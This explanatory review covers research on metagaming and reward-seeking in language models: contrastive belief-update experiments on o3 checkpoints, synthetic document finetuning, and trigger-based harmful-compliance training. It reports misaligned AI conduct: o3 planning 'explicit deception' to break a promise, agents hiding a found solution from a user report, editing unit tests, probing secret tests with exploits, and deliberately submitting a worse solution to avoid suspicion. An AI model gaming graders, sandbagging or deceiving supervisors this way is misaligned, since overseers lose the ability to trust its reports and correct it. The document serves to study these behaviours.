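Some of those passages can be read as ordinary caution. One, from the impossible coding task, is about whether hidden tests might check other aspects of the work. A careful programmer would consider the same possibility and write better software as a result. The definition of metagaming covers this because the tests lie outside the task as presented, so a high rate of metagaming includes some ordinary caution. Other passages are much harder to explain that way. One is about maximising the final reward of the conversation and caring only about the grade.

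The original researchers replied that they had never called metagaming harmful in itself. They had described it as useful reasoning that a model would need to get around safeguards. They had also looked for broader misalignment, using tests from earlier research on models that turn malicious after narrow training, and found none. Successful cheating had also remained very rare in the training run. This is a good answer to anyone who takes metagaming as proof of bad intentions, but it doesn't settle how to classify an individual passage.

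The monitor's labels contain some mistakes. It labeled a few samples as showing awareness of an alignment test but not metagaming, which the definitions don't allow. The paper attributes this to ambiguous wording. A constant rate of such errors couldn't explain the rise from 2% to 20.6%, so the errors would have to become more common during training. That isn't impossible, given how strange the model's vocabulary became, but strange vocabulary would also cause the monitor to miss real cases.

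A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* suggests that models' talk of graders and developers is partly rationalisation. According to the comment, capabilities training leaves a model with strong expectations about what a task requires. In an alignment test, these expectations can point towards something that a well-behaved assistant obviously shouldn't do, and the model then finds an interpretation in which the developers wanted it to do that. The comment compares this to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that some bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. A model whose own reasoning supplied this permission might do the wrong thing without adopting a malicious persona, which would explain why the researchers didn't find one.

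The incentive experiment also fits this account, though it looked like good evidence of strategic reasoning. If a model is inclined to do badly on the quiz and needs a justification, it will talk about the evaluation in the version where doing badly has a purpose, but not in the other version, where it has nothing to justify.

Other evidence suggests that such reasoning has some influence on behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found earlier that o3's remarks about alignment tests causally influenced how often it misbehaved. Anthropic's steering changed both behaviour and reward, which shouldn't happen if the steered representation merely accompanied the behaviour. The reasoning could also be a rationalisation and still influence behaviour, since a model may need to justify an action as wanted before taking it.

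In one transcript from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the history of the project's files and used it. Nothing forbade it from looking there. Its visible reasoning included the fact that the task was graded, but justified one choice partly on the grounds that a name was reasonably concise. The decoded description at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not merely like matching the grader. If the decoder was right, the model gave an ordinary engineering reason for something it did to satisfy the grader. Its final report to the user didn't mention the solution it had found.

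The effect of safety training on the tendency is also unclear. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up to the o3 work, found that the released o3 scored lower than two other versions of the model. In the discussion, a reader proposed that capabilities training creates a drive towards reward or appearing good, that safety training removes or at least masks this drive, and that further reinforcement learning probably brings it back. Someone replied that they agreed with the general impression and that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone", but that nobody knew how much of the reduction was masking. The original study offers some support for the last part of the reader's proposal. When OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, their reasoning about reward increased again, although the researchers did not look into this in depth.

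Developers can't just penalise reasoning about the grader and see whether it disappears, because a model trained against its written reasoning, or against a probe on its activations, may learn to avoid detection while still modelling its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using what current models write about graders to check whether other detection methods work, while that reasoning is still legible.

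## Do models act on what they believe the grader rewards?

Suppose two language models both add the missing sort to the novice's median function, one because the developer wants working code and the other because it expects a hidden test. As long as the test checks for what the developer wants, both models write the same answers, earn the same scores and receive the same updates. We can tell them apart only in a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

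In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what a model believes about its grader. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores aren't enough to show this, because a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may score well without representing a grader at all. Metagaming isn't enough either, since a model can reason at length about its grader and then do what the developer asked.

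### Why the prompt is the wrong place

The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and models sometimes act on it. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved towards the end of training) was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included stray metadata showing a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote the code the user preferred. Another model sided with users because, it reasoned, graders would reward it for doing so. Its answers alone would make it look loyal to users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, concludes that experiments of this kind can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

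The team therefore trained the belief into the model. In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers continue a model's training on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals, all written as if some claim were true. Claude Haiku 3.5 learned about the fictional Oxford study this way. The new documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never how an AI system responds, because a model might otherwise just copy the behaviour it had read about.

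The claims concern three choices in Python that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether code should catch errors or stop as soon as one occurs. Højmark and colleagues call the parties who hold preferences *authorities*. These are the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, which serves as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model. In one invented transcript, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling double quotes a commitment.

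### Belief transfer

The first attempts, which changed one belief at a time, failed. The team had built test models that each tried to please a known authority. One, built to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It started writing comprehensions because, according to its reasoning, the leadership would want to comply with EU law. The other test models behaved similarly, and how much they changed barely depended on whose preference the documents described.

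The team calls this *belief transfer*, and it would spoil the measurement even for a perfectly loyal model. Developers usually build graders to reward what people want, so a model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions could reasonably conclude that users like them too, and might then write them entirely for the users' sake.

The remedy is to give two authorities opposite preferences. The team trains one copy of the model on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and another authority $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. Each authority contributes about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, to each copy's training. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers measure the share of answers that contain $f$, which is $p_1$ for the first copy and $p_2$ for the second. They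 report the gap

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference. If $D$ stands for the users, the model has read that users don't like comprehensions, so a belief that users like them can no longer explain why it writes them.

The formula uses log-odds because plain percentages understate changes near 0 and 100. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 48% to 52% are both four points, but in log-odds the first is 1.65 and the second is 0.16.

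### Breaking a promise

The team also wrote documents about honesty, because using the wrong kind of quotation mark harms nobody. These documents describe situations in which a rule gets in the way of a task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

The researchers then gave the models a coding task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, the model must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table first lists the patterns one would expect from models with simpler motives, then shows how often two o3 checkpoints broke the promise. Both checkpoints come from the capabilities run in which metagaming increased, before any safety training.

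| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the model serves leadership | Rarely | Often | Negative |
| Expected if it values honesty itself | Rarely | Rarely | Near 0 |
| Expected if it finishes tasks out of habit | Often | Often | Near 0 |
| Expected if it serves the grader | Often | Rarely | Positive |
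| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\ln\frac{0.09}{0.91}=1.90+2.31\approx 4.2$$

and for the early one it is $-0.41+1.15\approx 0.75$. In terms of odds, swapping the two authorities' preferences made a broken promise about 68 times as likely in the late checkpoint and about twice as likely in the early one.

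When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, against the wishes of the leadership it had read about. The model would have looked very honest on a safety test that it expected to reward honesty.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. The opposite documents made it keep its word, which suggests it had already assumed that finishing the task would be rewarded. That would be a natural assumption after long training on coding tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty brought the subject to mind, regardless of who was supposed to want it. This effect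 occurs in both copies, so the subtraction should remove most of it.

In one transcript, which the team chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint weighed the two authorities. It recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, and considered whether the present task was checking for that. It concluded that the grader would run unit tests, that keeping its promise would make them fail, and that this therefore couldn't be the leadership's kind of evaluation. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

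In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

### Checking the instrument

These results depend on the gap tracking whom a model is trying to please, so the team applied the method to its test models, whose loyalties it knew. It had made them from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The team told the model to act for one authority in a workspace full of conflicting requests, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority looked like its own goal, and finetuned a copy on the result.

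On short Python problems, the test models favoured the authority they had learned to please in every comparison. For example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models still behaved broadly as expected, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

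The team blames this result on that particular model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, the loyalty to users had taken hold less firmly than the others, and earlier versions improved with more training data. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing model had moved towards users on all four sets. This defence is reasonable, but the method then seems better at detecting a change in a model's loyalties than at establishing which authority the model puts first. The documents about one authority might also be more convincing than those about another, which would bias the absolute gap.

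### From the early checkpoint to the late one

The comparison between o3 checkpoints measures changes, so it is less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers made 36 finetuned copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involve an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only coding style.

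Averaged over all 14, the gaps in the grader's favour over the users, the leadership and EU law all grew between the early and late checkpoints. The team estimates a probability above 99.9% for each increase. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew a little too.

Results varied a lot around this average. The gap between grader and users clearly grew on the short Python problems and on the task with the promise. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probability that it had grown was only 60 to 81%, depending on the authority. On coding tasks that came with a moral dilemma, it probably shrank. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that some tasks may bring the grader or the documents to mind less often.

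The later checkpoints may just make more use of what they have read. In the longest fifth of the reasoning on the ten added task sets, the share of samples that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the team kept only answers whose reasoning had recalled a preference correctly, but this filter discarded nearly all the early checkpoint's answers on those tasks.

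Holding recall constant may also remove part of the tendency that the team wants to measure, because a model that cares about its grader will presumably think of the grader's preferences more often. In one example, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotes, didn't mention the leadership's preference for double quotes, and used single quotes throughout.

### After training on cheating

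Redwood Research had separately trained two open models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted, and both learned to edit the tests. The team expected such models to be more responsive to graders in general. To test this, it measured how often they wrote comprehensions in short Python problems. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

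The documents never mention editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why a model changed how it builds lists. This is the best argument that the training taught something broader about satisfying graders. The figures cover one style feature on one set of tasks, but most other combinations of feature and tasks changed in the same direction. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the task with the promise, where it almost never wrote the error-catching code that one comparison depends on.

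### How much do invented documents prove?

The method assumes that finetuning on the documents changes a model's beliefs and nothing else important, but the team's own checks suggest that it changes more. After reading the documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited tests in only 2% of runs, no more than the original model. However, it got an impossible test to pass more often than the original did (39% against 16%), usually by writing a special case into its solution. The test models with known loyalties also became less loyal, acting for their chosen authority in about 70% of runs before the finetuning and roughly 40% after. Comparing the two copies should cancel many of these side effects, because both undergo the same kind of training, but both copies still differ from the model the researcher wanted to study.

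The models may not have believed the documents, whose claims are rather silly. A model that recognised them as fiction might behave as it thought the experimenters wanted. The team searched the models' reasoning for doubts about the documents and found no clear case. When the team asked directly, the o3 checkpoints could usually say who preferred what.

Some test models did worse. The leadership-pleasing model gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time when the documents had set EU law against the leadership. Training on the EU documents alone raised this to 100%, so the model could learn their content. When the team examined the wrong answers, they found that the model sometimes recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's in order to please it. This supports the team's view that loyalty was interfering with a belief the model had acquired.

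A gap near zero is still hard to interpret, because the model might not seek its grader's reward or might not have recalled the documents while it was working. The team had to adjust its set-up repeatedly before the effects appeared reliably, and says that for an unfamiliar model it would be hard to tell whether reward-seeking was absent or the set-up was poor. It also expects that more capable models may come to recognise such documents.

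Nearly all the tasks are short programming tasks. The researchers chose programming because graders are easy to notice there and because labs train on it heavily. Reward-seeking is therefore likely to show up in programming, but for the same reasons programming is a poor basis for estimating how common it is elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The same model might follow its grader when writing code but go by what usually satisfies people when chatting about holidays.

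The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, and ordinary users never talked to them. OpenAI did train gpt-oss-120b for safety before releasing it, and that model still tended to favour what it believed the grader rewarded. This is some evidence that safety training doesn't remove the tendency, but it rests on the size of a gap in one model, and the choice was between a comprehension and a loop, neither of which safety training would discourage. Running the honesty documents on o3 before and after its safety training would be more informative. If the training had taught the model to value honesty, the gap should shrink. If it had mainly taught the model what safety graders reward, new documents about those graders should still change its behaviour.

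### Two other ways to give a model a grader

The fictional Oxford study comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Further training covered only 47 of the study's 52 biases, but Claude Haiku 3.5 also exploited biases it had only read about. No reward had taught it those behaviours, so it must have connected them with the others through what it had learned about reward models.

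That generalisation is hard to explain as a collection of separate habits. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit biases, whereas nobody set out to make o3 follow its grader, so the earlier experiment shows that such a tendency is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. The experiment also didn't contrast what reward models score highly with what people like. A model that reads that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate could conclude that people like chocolate in recipes too, although this kind of inference becomes less plausible as the biases get stranger.

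*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment that put a claim about the grader in the prompt. Most of the paper concerns models that have learned to follow a written constitution, but this experiment used the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. Half of the training prompts began with a paragraph from "John", who said that he was one of the graders on the model's training run, that he gave low scores to hedging, and that the conversation should stay between them. Training rewarded harmful answers when John's paragraph was present and penalised them when it was absent.

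Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without John's paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and fewer than 1% without it. For 94% of the harmful answers, its reasoning included the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22% of cases, it also noted that the conversation might be a test but answered anyway.

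The model's own words make this look like reward-seeking, but here the model learned the connection between John's paragraph and the behaviour from the reward itself. Khursheed and colleagues describe the paragraph as an arbitrary trigger, and in their main experiments a request disguised as a maths problem also worked. The chatbot that learned to validate users who liked red shows that a trigger can have little to do with the behaviour it sets off. In contrast, the documents about o3's grader came with no reward for any style of code, so the shift they caused had to come from a tendency the model already had.

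The model was responding at least partly to the meaning of John's claim. A paraphrase that avoided the original key words also produced harmful answers, while openers that denied the claim in almost the same words were less effective at producing them.

Its stated reason is weaker evidence. After the same kind of training, the constitution-trained models in the main experiments answered about as many harmful requests as the original model did. Before 92% of these answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way 34% of the time. Similar rewards had produced similar behaviour with quite different justifications, so John's approval may have been just the most readily available justification.

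### Pursuit or habit?

A simple habit of finishing tasks can't explain the contrastive gap, because that habit would operate whatever the model had read. A subtler habit is harder to rule out, since reinforcement learning might teach a model to do whatever it has learned scores well without making the score itself a goal. A model with that habit would also follow the documents, as o3 did.

A model that pursues approval should look for another way to get it when the usual way is blocked, and should lose interest when no approval is available. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples of the first behaviour. In an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. In a case reported by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted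 a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only had a habit of submitting whatever scores best would not have chosen the worse solution.

Other behaviour looks more like habit. The team asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, in a plain chat, about a preference it had learned from the documents. In 23 of 96 samples it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to consult a code repository, web page or other source that wasn't there. The chat had no files or search tool, and the model had nothing to gain by looking. It seems to have carried over a way of working that was rewarded in training.

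Contrastive documents could test whether a model stops following the grader's preferences when its output isn't scored. They might state that the grader rewards comprehensions but never scores one-off scripts, and that users prefer loops everywhere. A model that seeks the grader's approval should then write comprehensions only in code the grader scores, while a model that follows the grader's taste out of habit would also write them in one-off scripts. The documents could also vary the size of the reward, to test whether the model sacrifices more of what users want when the reward is larger.

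Even a model that passed these tests might want approval only as a means. The team's definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later, since the two act alike while someone is overseeing them. They should act differently once the scores no longer have consequences. Researchers could test this with documents claiming that developers still record scores but no longer use them to change or select models. Only a model that values approval for its own sake would then have reason to keep pleasing the grader. However, a model with a longer-term aim would have the most to lose by believing those documents if they were false.
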